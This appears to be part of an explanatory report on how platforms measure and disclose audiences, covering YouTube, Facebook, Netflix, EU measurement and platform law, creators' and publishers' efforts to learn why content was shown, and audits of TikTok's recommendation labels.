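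Ritchie also said that co-views brought YouTube into line with television industry standards, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube adds co-view counts to CTV metrics*. This is only partly true. Television ratings count people instead of sets, but they normally give the average audience across all the minutes of a programme, while a YouTube view requires only one frame. If a million people each watched two minutes of a ten-minute video, YouTube would report a million views. A ratings company would divide the two million minutes of viewing by ten and report an average audience of 200,000. Adding co-viewers to YouTube's figure does not close this gap. Press Publish reports that the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, has asked platforms to agree on what a view is, and that YouTube says the change will not affect its position in Nielsen's rankings.

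### Facebook's wrong average

YouTube's counts are at least consistent with its published definitions. Facebook's best-known measurement error came from not following its own definition. It gave advertisers and publishers a figure for the average time people spent watching a video, which should have been the total watch time divided by the number of people who played it. Instead, Facebook divided the watch time from all plays by the number of views, which it counted only after three seconds of watching.

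Suppose a video has 1,000 plays, of which 400 last an average of 1.5 seconds and 600 last an average of 10 seconds. The total watch time is 600 + 6,000 = 6,600 seconds, so the true average is 6.6 seconds. Facebook's method divided the total by only the 600 longer plays and gave 11 seconds, which is 67% too high.

In September 2016 Facebook acknowledged that the figure had been wrong for two years. It had told Publicis Media, a large buyer of advertising, that the overstatement was probably between 60% and 80%. Facebook said the error had not affected what it charged. A group of advertisers sued, arguing that the inflated figures had led them to buy more video advertising and pay more for it. They claimed that the overstatement was between 150% and 900%, and that Facebook had known about it for more than a year before disclosing it. Facebook denied this, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $40 million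 to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing.

The two sides were in effect disagreeing about what share of plays lasted at least three seconds. The reported average equals the true average divided by that share, so the size of the error depends only on the share. An overstatement of 60% to 80% means that between 56% and 63% of plays reached three seconds. The advertisers' range would require a share between 10% and 40%. The two sides settled, so no court decided which was right.

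An auditor with access to the logs could have found the mistake by recalculating one average. In February 2017 Facebook agreed to an audit by the Media Rating Council (MRC), the body that accredits US ratings services. Auditing a modelled figure such as YouTube's co-views would be harder, because there is no record of who was in the room to check it against. The council is still working out its rules for newer methods. MediaPost's *MRC Issues 'Interim' Guidance On AI In Media Measurement* (2026) describes nine principles that the council published in July ahead of a larger update.

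### What outside measurers can report

Ratings companies can measure platform viewing on television sets without relying on the platforms' own totals. Since 2021 Nielsen has published The Gauge, a free monthly report that divides the time Americans spend watching television among broadcast channels, cable channels and individual streaming services. In July 2025 YouTube had 13.4% of the total and Netflix 8.8%. Unlike view counts, these shares are comparable, because Nielsen measures every service by time spent watching. But they leave out viewing on phones and computers, and they don't show which of YouTube's millions of channels people watched.

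Barb, the UK ratings body, tried to fill that second gap. It already reported on programmes that broadcasters such as Channel 4 and ITV put on YouTube, and in July 2025 it began daily reports on 200 YouTube channels (Daily Research News, *Barb Pauses Pioneering YouTube Data after Legal Letter*, 2026). Its research partner, Kantar Media, identified what panel households were watching on their televisions by matching the sound, as ratings companies also do for ordinary broadcasts. Barb could then compare a children's programme's audience on YouTube, such as that of *Peppa Pig*, with its audience elsewhere (Tubefilter, *Advertisers express disappointment after the firms measuring YouTube like TV are ordered*, 2026).

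The service lasted about six months. In January 2026 the press reported that Google, which owns YouTube, had sent Barb and Kantar Media letters demanding that they stop. The Media Leader reported that Google accused them of breaching YouTube's terms of service by accessing data that helped them attribute viewing to individual creators. YouTube told journalists that it had long given outsiders access for research, but they had to follow its rules. Barb confirmed receiving a letter and declined to comment further. Barb paused the service, and BestMediaInfo's *Google faces criticism after blocking YouTube–TV audience comparison* reported that discussions were continuing.

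Google's objection may not have been only contractual. PPC Land's *YouTube forced Barb to halt UK TV measurement after legal threat* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company did not consider the figures representative. Any panel measures small channels' audiences poorly, so the worry is reasonable for those channels, but broadcasters' smaller channels have the same problem, and the usual remedy is to publish a margin of error. MediaCat's *Google demands Barb stops measuring YouTube on TV* mentions speculation that YouTube disliked what the comparison showed. Thinkbox, which promotes television advertising for UK commercial broadcasters, said YouTube "needs to be transparent", according to Campaign Asia's *Google criticised after blocking measurement comparing YouTube and TV*. Thinkbox's members compete with YouTube for advertisers, so they would benefit from any comparison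 that favoured television.

The dispute shows that outside measurers are in a weaker position than they were in the broadcasting era. Anyone with an aerial can record a broadcast and match a panel's viewing to it. On YouTube, a measurer has to link each sound to a particular channel, and Google controls access to the data that makes this practical. Netflix, by contrast, chose to join Barb in 2022, and Barb reports audiences for individual Netflix programmes.

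### Streaming services' own figures

For most of its history as a streaming service, Netflix published only occasional figures for its hits, so the people who made its programmes had to negotiate without knowing how many people watched them. In December 2023 it released a report on more than 18,000 titles, covering almost all viewing in the first half of that year, and it has since published these reports twice a year. The first season of *The Night Agent* was the most-watched title in the first report, with 812 million hours viewed. Ted Sarandos, the company's co-chief executive, said that keeping such data private had created mistrust among producers and the press.

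Netflix's main measure, also called a view, is the total hours people spent watching a title divided by its running time. If people spend 20 million hours on a two-hour film, Netflix reports 10 million views. The figure would be the same whether 10 million households finished the film or 20 million stopped halfway through. The reports also leave out viewers' ages and the breakdown of hours by country.

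The first report followed strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors, who had demanded a share of the success of streaming programmes. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract required streaming services to tell the guild the total hours subscribers spent watching each of their own high-budget programmes, in the United States and abroad. The guild had to keep these figures confidential but could share aggregated information with its members. Individual writers therefore gained no right to publish a programme's viewing figures or compare them publicly with a rival's.

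The contract also created a bonus for programmes whose US views in the first 90 days equalled at least 20% of the service's US subscribers. Views are hours watched divided by running time, as in Netflix's reports. For a service with 80 million US subscribers, the threshold is 16 million views, or 128 million hours for an eight-hour series. The actors' union won a bonus with the same threshold, and a quarter of that money goes into a fund for performers on other streaming programmes. Because these bonuses tie pay to viewing figures, the unions have a strong reason to care whether the figures are accurate. But the services still produce both the hours and the subscriber numbers.

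### Article 24 of the European Media Freedom Act

The European Union has gone further by regulating audience measurement directly. Article 24 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires all measurement systems to follow seven principles: transparency, impartiality, inclusiveness, proportionality, non-discrimination, comparability and verifiability. It places extra duties on proprietary systems, meaning those that a company runs outside the standards agreed by the industry. As Coimisiún na Meán's *Audience measurement*, a summary by Ireland's media regulator, explains, their providers must do three things:

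- explain their methods to media companies and advertisers
- have an independent auditor examine those methods every year
- give media companies measurement data on request.

A media company can request data on its own content, including figures that the provider has not aggregated. The act protects trade secrets, which a provider could use as a reason to withhold details of a model.

According to Coimisiún na Meán, these duties apply particularly to the systems that online platforms use. If YouTube's co-viewing estimate falls under them, the company would have to explain its method to European media companies and advertisers and have it independently audited every year. But Article 24 would not have saved Barb's service. The UK is outside the EU, and each media company has a right only to the results for its own content, so a ratings body could not use that right to demand data on 200 channels.

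The act also favours measurement that the industry organises jointly. Médiamétrie's *The crucial role of independent audience measurement* (2025) reads the act's introductory text as ranking such systems above proprietary ones. Médiamétrie, France's main ratings company, would gain from that reading. The text does say that measurement should in principle follow widely accepted industry arrangements, but the act regulates proprietary systems instead of banning them. Platforms have had little reason to join the industry's systems. Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, has said that the major platforms stay out of joint industry committees and rely on their own uncertified figures, according to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, a research centre in Florence.

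Before the rules took effect, broadcasters warned in ACT, EBU and egta's *Joint Media Industry Position EMFA Audience Measurement Guidelines* (2025) that parts of the article were unclear, and asked the European Commission for guidelines. The Commission has since published them, but Cullen International's *EU rules on audience measurement* (2026) notes that they are not binding. In November 2026, Cullen International still described national implementation as slow, although some joint industry committees were making progress on including platforms and streaming services. A Commission study, *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026), concluded in October that advertisers and publishers still lacked the information to make informed decisions about where to spend their money. The study covered EU rules on online advertising more broadly, including the Digital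 Markets Act, which requires the most powerful platforms to share some data with advertisers and publishers.

Article 24 gives readers and viewers no right to see this information. Its main purpose is to help media companies understand how platforms allocate and price advertising, according to van Drunen, Dodds and colleagues (2026) in *EU Audience Measurement Regulation*. They point out that newsrooms also use audience figures when deciding what to cover. An editor who drops a subject because its videos get few views may be reacting to a change in the definition of a view, or to a model's estimate of who was watching.

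## How a producer can find out why content was or was not shown

A creator whose videos usually reach 50,000 people posts one that reaches 2,000. Even if the count is accurate, it doesn't explain the drop. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) gives three possible causes. There may be no demand for this kind of video. People may want such videos but find this one unattractive, for example because of its quality. Or many other creators may offer something similar.

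The platform can also cause a drop, either by demoting the video or by changing how it ranks everyone's videos. Each cause calls for a different response.

| Cause | What the platform can check | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| No demand | Predicted interest in the subject among all users | Change the subject |
| Weak quality | How viewers reacted, compared with similar videos | Make the next video better |
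| Crowded supply | How many similar videos competed for the same viewers | Find a less crowded subject |
| Demotion | Its moderation records | Appeal, or stop breaking the rule |
| Change of ranking | Its record of updates, and their effect on other producers | Adapt, or wait |

Boutilier and his co-authors, all at Google Research, argue that a platform can tell the first three causes apart because it has a model of what all its users like and can see all the available content. A creator deals with only a small part of the audience, so may not be able to tell which cause applies. They call this gap a key source of economic inefficiency, since creators have to find out what works by making content that fails.

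The platform's diagnosis is still only an estimate. The platform has little evidence about the quality of a video that few people saw, and none if the video was not among the candidates first selected. Causes can also overlap, as when a mediocre video does well for months until someone posts a better one on the same subject.

### What an explanation is worth

An invented example shows how much a creator might gain from knowing why their content was not shown. Suppose there are three equally likely causes: no demand, weak quality and crowded supply. Better editing would cost 100 and bring in 240, but only if weak quality was the cause. The expected return is 240 ÷ 3 = 80, which is less than the cost, so a creator who doesn't know the cause does not invest. If the creator knew that weak quality was the cause, they would invest and gain 140.

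A creator who knew the cause would pay for editing only when quality was to blame. This would gain 140 in one case out of three:

value of knowing the cause = 1/3 × (240 − 100) ≈ 47

Without that knowledge, the creator forgoes an average of 47, and viewers miss out on better videos.

An incomplete explanation can also help. The creator should invest whenever the chance that quality is the problem exceeds 100 ÷ 240, or about 42%. Suppose the platform reveals only whether crowding is the cause. If it isn't, the chance that quality is the problem rises to one in two and the expected return to 120, so investing gains 20 on average. Crowding is ruled out in two cases out of three, so the information is worth about 13.

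| What the creator learns | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Whether crowded supply is the cause | 13 |
| Whether weak quality is the cause, from a message that is right 80% of the time | 24 |
| The cause, with certainty | 47 |

An explanation that is wrong one time in five is therefore worth only about half as much as a reliable one. If demotion and a change of ranking are also possible, and all five causes are equally likely, knowing the cause for certain is worth 28, because better editing helps in fewer cases. These figures count only the benefit of better editing. A creator who learned that a subject was crowded could also switch to another, so a full explanation would be worth more.

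### What a platform could share

The most direct option is for the platform to tell creators why their content was or was not shown. Boutilier and colleagues warn that these explanations could expose users' personal data, competitors' plans or sensitive details of the ranking system. They suggest that platforms could instead share totals, such as the predicted audience for a kind of video that few people make. A platform could also suggest a subject to a particular creator, or advertise neglected audiences in a marketplace open to everyone.

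These suggestions would have to make sense to a person. A recommender system often represents videos as points in a mathematical space, and telling a creator to make a video at a particular point would not help. The researchers propose using generative AI to turn such a point into a written description or a sample image.

Even a clear suggestion may not persuade a creator. The platform is predicting demand for a video that does not exist, and the creator bears the loss if the prediction is wrong. The creator may also lack the skills to make the video or distrust the platform's advice. Coordinating creators is also difficult. If a platform tells ten creators about an untapped audience of 50,000 and all ten respond, each gets about 5,000 viewers. When two creators share one audience, each may refuse to move in the hope that the platform will ask the other.

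Platforms have a reason to help creators, because they need them to stay. In one of the paper's examples, five viewers prefer creator A, three prefer creator B, and a creator who gets fewer than four viewers quits. If the platform shows everyone their favourite, B leaves, and B's three viewers are left with A. If it instead sends B one viewer who only slightly prefers A, both creators stay.

That solution gives A a smaller audience for a reason unrelated to A's videos. Boutilier and colleagues wrote that few, if any, large platforms plan across their whole system like this. If one did, A would see only that the audience had shrunk by a fifth.

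### When a platform steers people for its own benefit

Producers often suspect that a platform doesn't show their content because it earns more when people watch something else. A small audience is weak evidence of this, because a recommender system has to leave almost everything out. In *Regulating recommender systems*, Budzinski and Stöhr argue that some pre-selection is necessary when there is too much to look through, and that personalised selection matches people better with what they like.

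Recommendations can benefit producers too. *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* (Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani, 2023) cites a field experiment on Spotify in which recommendations increased the number of podcasts people streamed. Each listener's choices became less varied, but listeners as a group played a wider range of podcasts. That wider range may matter more to the maker of an obscure podcast than how varied any one listener's choices are.

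Economists and lawyers who study steering need a way to distinguish useful selection from self-interested selection. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) defines the term in its title as a combination of information power and intermediation power. Information power is control over what users notice and compare. Intermediation power comes from producers' dependence on the platform to reach those users. A film critic has some information power but doesn't decide which films cinemas show. A large video platform has both powers, since it influences what people want to watch and decides which producers can reach them.

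Franck and Peitz compare platforms' objectives with an independent-advice benchmark, which is the recommendation a user would get from an adviser with no stake in the choice. They list fifteen other objectives that could lead a platform to depart from it, including selling its own products, charging for prominence, creating more space for advertisements, learning users' preferences and keeping people on the service. Some are benign, such as safety and the public interest, so a departure from the benchmark isn't necessarily an abuse.

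In a second paper, Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, give a simple scoring rule for products:

score = predicted value to the user − α × price

The platform chooses α, the weight it gives to price. At α = 0 it ignores price, and at α = 1 it ranks products by how much better off the buyer would be. Suppose product A is worth 30 to a buyer and costs 20, while B is worth 26 and costs 12. The platform earns a commission of 6 on A and 1 on B. The table adds a rule under which the platform also counts its commission.

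| Ranking rule | A's score | B's score | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value only (α = 0) | 30 | 26 | A |
| Value minus price (α = 1) | 10 | 14 | B |
| Value minus price, plus commission | 16 | 15 | A |

B's seller sees A in first place but can't tell whether the platform ignored prices or counted its commission. If the two products cost the same to make, ignoring prices gives equal weight to buyers' and sellers' gains, because a higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers. A platform could therefore ignore prices without being careless or self-serving.

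### How steering excludes or exploits producers

Franck and Peitz divide harmful steering into foreclosure and exploitation. Foreclosure means weakening competitors that sell on the platform or offer another route to its users. The familiar form is self-preferencing, in which a platform ranks its own products above similar ones from other sellers. A platform can also foreclose rivals without selling anything itself. *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm* (Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025) describes evidence that travel sites give a lower rank to hotels that charge less on a competing site. This discourages hotels from offering a better deal elsewhere, which protects the travel site from its rivals.

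Exploitation means using control over visibility to take more money from people who have no alternative. A platform could, for example, reduce unpaid reach so that producers pay for advertising. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, raised a related possibility in an opinion on online video, summarised in its *Online video content creation* (2026). A platform might give less prominence to videos that a brand has paid a creator to make, so that the brand buys advertising from the platform instead. The authority also worried that platforms might one day favour their own AI-generated videos. It presented these as competition risks, not as practices it had found.

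Producers can also lose out without anyone intending it. Fletcher and colleagues describe how a system that learns from past clicks has more data about items it has already shown. It may therefore favour popular items and established sellers, and the new clicks they receive then strengthen the pattern. A newcomer who suspects sabotage may be shown less often only because the system has too little data about their items.

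### How to test for steering

An unequal ranking does not by itself prove any of this. Franck and Peitz say an investigator has to work out how visible each item was and how far this changed people's choices, what ranking would be a fair comparison, why the platform treated the items differently, and whether the different treatment caused the supposed harm.

The answer can depend on the comparison chosen, because producers respond to the ranking rule. In the example above, suppose the platform switches from ranking by value only to ranking by value minus price. At current prices, B moves into first place. A buyer who follows the ranking is better off by 4, but gets a product worth 26 instead of 30. If both products cost the same to make, buyers and sellers together lose 4. But A's seller might cut the price from 20 to 15, raising A's score to 15 and returning it to first place. The buyer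 would then get the better product for 5 less than before, and the combined loss would disappear.

Whether Amazon appears to favour its own products depends on how visibility is measured. Pires and colleagues describe a study by Joel Waldfogel of more than 8 million search results, in which Amazon's own products ranked an average of 24 places above similar products from other sellers. This advantage shrank after the European Commission named Amazon a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act in September 2023. Lukas Jürgensmeier and Bernd Skiera measured a product's total exposure, which includes recommendation panels and notifications as well as search results. They found little evidence that Amazon systematically favoured its own products in three countries.

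Both results can be true, since a product can rank high in search and get little exposure elsewhere. Total exposure is more closely tied to sales than search rank is, but a high search rank could still be decisive for a seller who relies mainly on search.

Streaming services are harder to judge. Netflix typically pays a fixed fee for a programme, so it saves nothing immediately by directing viewers to its own productions. *Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Jeon and Drugov, 2026) models two incentives that arise over time. Promoting its own programmes strengthens a service's position in future negotiations with outside producers, while promoting whichever programmes looked better at the outset makes subscribers expect more from the service. Depending on which incentive is stronger, the service may favour its own programmes or outside producers'. A study that found no preference for a service's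 own programmes would therefore not prove that its recommendations were unbiased.

Competition between platforms may not solve the problem either. *Recommendation Power and Competition* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) gives conditions under which two competing firms both bias their recommendations, although they would not if their products were more different. The Digital Markets Act bans gatekeepers from favouring their own products in rankings, but Franck and Peitz point out that it does not regulate recommendation power as such.

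An individual producer can rarely run these tests. Waldfogel could collect Amazon's search results from outside, but a creator cannot see other users' video feeds. Producers mostly have to rely on their own figures, notices from platforms, and the courts.

### Analytics, comparisons and guesses

Creators usually start with the platform's private analytics. On YouTube these include a video's impressions, its click-through rate (the percentage of impressions that led to a view), and how long people watched. Creators often take many impressions with few clicks as a sign of a dull title or thumbnail, and many clicks with short viewing times as a sign of a disappointing video.

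A video's click-through rate can mislead its creator because the platform decides who is shown the video. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times to a creator's regular viewers, who click 10% of the time, and then 20,000 times to strangers, who click 2% of the time. The overall click-through rate falls from 10% to about 2.4%, even though total clicks rise from 100 to 500. A creator who looked only at the rate would conclude that something had gone wrong.

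A low impression count is even harder to interpret. It could result from a poor prediction, a demotion or strong competition, and a creator's analytics do not list the videos that were shown instead. Pires and colleagues add that platforms often give affiliates and preferred partners details that other sellers do not get, such as click rates and information about ranking factors.

Few creators are in a position to demand a fuller explanation from platforms. In a survey by the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, 80% of the creators who responded described their bargaining power with platforms as weak or very weak, and well-known creators said much the same at its hearings. The authority recommended that platforms employ enough people to explain a drop in visibility to creators of any size, and that they be more open about changes to their algorithms.

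Creators can also compare their figures before and after a change. The main risk is mistaking chance variation for an effect of the change. Suppose half of a channel's videos, at random, get 5,000 views and the other half get 15,000. If the creator redesigns the thumbnails after a video that got 5,000, the next one will get 10,000 on average. The new design will seem to have doubled the audience even if it made no difference.

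Comparing a channel with similar ones can help a producer find out why its views fell. If one creator's views fall by 40% while those of 20 similar channels fall by 35%, most of the drop probably has a shared cause, such as a new ranking model, a school holiday or a new definition of a view. Public view counts do not show which of these it was.

An experiment gives clearer results. YouTube lets creators test several thumbnails on one video by showing different versions to different viewers over the same period, so timing cannot explain the result. But creators can test only things they control. For example, they cannot have YouTube lift a demotion for half the audience to measure its effect.

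Many creators guess at what platforms don't tell them, and share their guesses with each other. In *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip* (2019), the media scholar Sophie Bishop studied beauty vloggers and the industry around them. The vloggers exchanged theories about the recommender system and changed their work to fit, hoping for a steadier income. Bishop treats this gossip as a serious form of knowledge, since pooling experiences is one of the few ways to notice a pattern that no single creator could see.

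In *Playing the Visibility Game* (2019), Kelley Cotter analysed online discussions among Instagram influencers. Some thought Instagram rewarded real relationships with followers, while others thought that imitating the signs of a relationship would work as well. Influencers would spend their working days very differently depending on which theory they followed. Neither Bishop's study nor Cotter's tested whether the theories were correct, and outsiders lacked the ranking data to do so.

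### Demotion notices and *Mekić v X*

When the cause is demotion, producers in the EU have a right to an explanation. Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to send a statement of reasons when it restricts content that it considers illegal or contrary to its terms. Demotion counts as a restriction, as do removal, suspension of payments and closure of an account. The statement must cover:

- what the platform restricted and, where relevant, where and for how long
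- the facts behind the decision, and whether the platform used automated tools
- the law or term that the content supposedly broke
- how to challenge the decision.

Article 17 does not cover most cases where content gets a smaller audience than its producer hoped for. A platform that expects few people to enjoy a video can rank it last without sending a notice, because it has not accused the producer of breaking a rule. Nor does it have to send one when a new ranking model halves a channel's audience. A producer who receives no notice therefore can't tell whether the platform was required to send one.

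Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, had to go to court to find out why X had restricted his account. In October 2023 he posted on X about criticism of a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material. Other users then told him they could no longer find his account. Mekić, who paid for X's Premium service, wrote to the company and received an automated reply promising a review. In January 2024 X's lawyers confirmed that the post had triggered a temporary restriction and that a review had found no violation of X's rules.

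The judgment, Court of Amsterdam (2024), lists the restrictions on Mekić's account that X admitted. The account was not suggested when people tried to mention it, his posts did not appear in search results, and people who did not follow him did not see his posts in their timelines. In his first complaint, Mekić had mentioned only that people could not find him by searching.

A shadow ban is a restriction that the platform doesn't tell the user about. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) explains why some shadow bans are harder to detect than others. Anyone can detect removal from search by typing in a name. Demotion in a feed is much harder to prove, because a post may be missing from someone's timeline for many ordinary reasons. A producer who suspects it may have to rely on the platform to admit it.

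X argued that Article 17 did not apply because it had restricted a whole account rather than specific posts. The court replied that restricting an account also restricts the posts in it. X also said that the number of posts on its service made sending such notices impossible, but the court noted that the DSA places extra duties on large platforms. The court also considered X's terms unfair to consumers because they allowed it to withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason. It found that X had broken its contract and Article 17, and Mekić received the $1.87 he had asked for as compensation for the lost Premium service.

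According to Leerssen, this was the first award of damages under the DSA. Mekić represented himself in a European small claims procedure, which kept the case simple and cheap, but few producers have his legal training. The court did not order X to send a new explanation, because Mekić had received one during the case. By the time he learned the reason, about three months after the restriction began, the restriction had already ended.

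### Using data protection law

Mekić also used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them. X gave him notes from its internal moderation system but blacked out large parts as trade secrets. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that he had received only about 10% of his data.

In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely rejected X's secrecy claims. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that the judges read the full notes and considered each type of redaction separately. X could not explain how showing Mekić its labels for adult content or spam would help anyone evade its systems. The court let X withhold employees' names. It also let X give only the day of each automated action, because exact times might help people who run bots. X faced a fine of €4,000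 for each day it failed to comply.

This route can reveal more than a statement of reasons because it covers how the platform has classified a person, even if no restriction followed. But a list of labels does not show how much each one reduced the audience. The case also took two and a half years. The right covers personal data, so it suits an individual creator better than a publishing company.

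Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, won much more money with a similar argument. Leerssen reports that Meta had to pay him €27,279.03 for wrongful and undisclosed restrictions that predated the DSA. The court in Ghent relied on the GDPR's rules about automated decisions. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court held that mentioning "automated processing" in a privacy policy was not enough, and that Meta had to give useful information about the logic behind its decisions. Vandendriessche had to appeal to get this result, and the translation published by Global Freedom of Expression (2025) dates the first judgment to January 2022 and the final one to June 2024.

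### Ranking disclosure for businesses

Since July 2020, the EU's platform-to-business regulation has given businesses that sell through a platform a further right. The platform must describe in its terms the main factors that determine ranking and explain why those factors matter more than others. It must also say whether paying can improve a rank. Because this description is part of the terms, the platform normally has to give notice before changing it.

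The regulation would rarely help the creator whose audience fell to 2,000. A description that lists relevance, price and customer ratings applies to every seller, so it cannot explain why one of them dropped in the rankings. Platforms don't have to disclose their algorithms, partly because people could use the details to manipulate rankings. A platform can also retrain its model every day without changing the description. The regulation protects businesses that offer goods or services to consumers through a platform, so it may not cover a creator whose income is a share of advertising revenue.

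The regulation may be repealed, as the European Commission proposed in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026, when the Parliament did not yet have one. MediaLaws' *Digital omnibus legislative tracker* lists a committee vote on an opinion on 10 November but no final adoption, so the regulation remains in force.

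Repeal would also affect the Digital Markets Act. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that this act relies on the regulation's definitions of services such as search engines, and argues that legislators would have to renegotiate it first. If legislators repeal the regulation, producers could still read the plain-language list of ranking factors that the DSA requires platforms to give users, but they would lose some rights designed for businesses, including advance notice of new terms.

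### Publishers and AI answers

News publishers have a newer version of the same problem with AI answer services, such as ChatGPT and the summaries at the top of Google's search results, which use web pages to write a reply for each user. A publisher wants to know whether a service used its article, for which questions, and whether the reader saw where the information came from.

The publisher's own server records show when an AI company's software identified itself and fetched a page, but one visit might contribute to thousands of answers or to none. A model that learned from the article during training can also use that knowledge later without fetching the page again.

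A publisher learns little more from counting clicks, because very few people who read an AI summary of its work click through to it. The Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). When a results page had a summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1%. Without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Summaries may not have caused the whole difference, since Google may show them for questions that need less reading.

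Search statistics can also hide the cause of a fall in traffic. In 2025 Google told website owners that its Search Console reports counted appearances in AI summaries together with ordinary search results. Suppose a publisher's pages appear 60,000 times as ordinary results, with an 8% click rate, and 40,000 times in AI summaries, with a 0.5% click rate. The combined report shows 100,000 appearances and 5,000 clicks. If the split changes to 20,000 ordinary results and 80,000 appearances in AI summaries, clicks fall to 2,000 while total appearances stay the same. The publisher might blame its headlines, although the click rate for each kind of link has not changed.

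A publisher can ask an AI service questions and note which sources the service cites. This may catch a misquotation or a missing credit, but answers can vary with the wording of the question, the user and the day. The publisher also doesn't know which questions its readers are asking, so it cannot tell how many readers have received an answer based on its work.

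## How a user can find out why an item appeared

A user of a very large platform in the EU can look in four places for an explanation of why a video appeared. Some platforms attach a "why am I seeing this" label to individual items. All very large platforms must publish the main factors in their ranking. They must also offer a feed that does not use profiling (the automated use of personal data to infer someone's interests or behaviour), which the user can compare with the usual feed. EU data protection law also lets people request the data a company holds about them.

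| Means | What the user gets | What it leaves out | Possible sign of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on an item | One or more reasons for that item | Other reasons, and how much each mattered | A reason that refers to something the user never did |
| Published ranking factors | The main factors for everyone | How they combined for one item | No change in the feed when the user's behaviour changes |
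| Feed without profiling | A second selection to compare | Which part of the profile made the difference | A setting that switches itself off |
| Personal data request | Records of activity, and some inferences | Scores, and items the system passed over | Missing items, or interests the user doesn't have |

### How many people know that software selects their feed

None of this helps people who think they are seeing everything. *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015), by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, studied 40 Facebook users, 25 of whom did not know that an algorithm chose the posts in their feed. The researchers built a tool that showed participants all their friends' posts next to the ones Facebook had selected. Participants were most upset when posts from close friends and family were missing. Many had assumed that those friends were deliberately excluding them.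 By the end of the study most were satisfied with Facebook's selection, and months later they reported feeling more in control of the site.

In the same year, Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray surveyed 464 Facebook users, and about three quarters believed they did not see everything their friends posted. The results differ partly because the studies asked different questions. People can notice that posts are missing without knowing that software left them out.

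Later surveys also found large gaps in people's knowledge. In the Reuters Institute's 2018 international survey, only about three in ten people knew that computer analysis made most decisions about which news stories people saw on Facebook. The same year, the Pew Research Center found that 53% of adult Facebook users in the US felt they did not understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not. Gran, Booth and Bucher reported in 2021 that about six in ten people in Norway had little or no awareness of algorithms. These surveys had different questions and respondents, so they do not show whether awareness is rising. The Pew and Norwegian figures also rely on people's judgement of their own knowledge, which may be wrong.

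### Labels on individual items

In December 2022, TikTok announced labels explaining why a video was recommended. Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* welcomed the idea but said the explanations were as limited as those other companies gave for advertisements. A reporter for dot.LA tried the feature for a week and a half and found that some videos had no explanation. The labels on a Christmas sangria recipe said that the reporter had shared similar videos and that the video was popular in the country. The first reason was plausible, since the reporter did send recipes to friends.

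Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou tested the labels more systematically in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (2024). They used sock-puppet accounts, which simulate users so that researchers can record what a platform shows them. Because software controlled everything each account did, they could compare the reasons TikTok gave with the account's real behaviour and with information about the video. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that some accounts liked videos, shared them or followed other users, while others did none of these.

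Some reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation. Many other reasons did not match the account's activity. One account that had never posted a comment received the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos TikTok recommended to it.

A real user who never comments would notice this mistake, but one who comments occasionally probably would not, because the reason would sound plausible even if TikTok had chosen it in the same faulty way. The 34% comes from one account, so it is not an error rate for the whole service. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* also found that results about TikTok go out of date quickly, so the labels may have changed since.

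### True explanations and complete ones

An accurate label can still explain very little. In a hypothetical example, a video needs a score of 0.40 to appear on the user's screen and gets 0.50, which is made up of three parts.

| Factor | Contribution | Score without it | Would the video still appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user watched similar videos to the end | 0.30 | 0.20 | No |
| The user follows similar accounts | 0.15 | 0.35 | No |
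| The video is popular in the user's country | 0.05 | 0.45 | Yes |

A label that gave only the third reason, the video's popularity in the country, would be true, but the video would have appeared even without that factor. If 10,000 videos are popular in that country and the user has seen 200 of them, the same reason applies to the 9,800 they haven't seen. A complete explanation would list all three factors and how much each contributed. Real models combine factors in more complicated ways, so even the platform might struggle to produce such a list.

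Researchers found this problem in Facebook's advertising labels years before TikTok had any. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou et al., 2018) examined advertisements and their explanations, collected from 35 volunteers through a browser extension. The researchers also bought advertisements aimed at volunteers, so they knew which targeting criteria Facebook should disclose. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Besides age, gender and location, Facebook revealed at most one of the characteristics an advertiser had selected, and it tended to pick the one that most users shared. An advertiser could therefore have hidden a sensitive criterion, such as an interest in a disease, by adding a common one, such as owning a mobile phone. Some explanations also suggested criteria that the advertiser had never chosen.

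*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) analysed data from real TikTok users and automated accounts, and separated videos that matched interests a user had already shown from those that tried out something new. The first kind made up between a third and a half of the first thousand videos. For much of the rest, an accurate explanation might be that TikTok was testing how the user would react.

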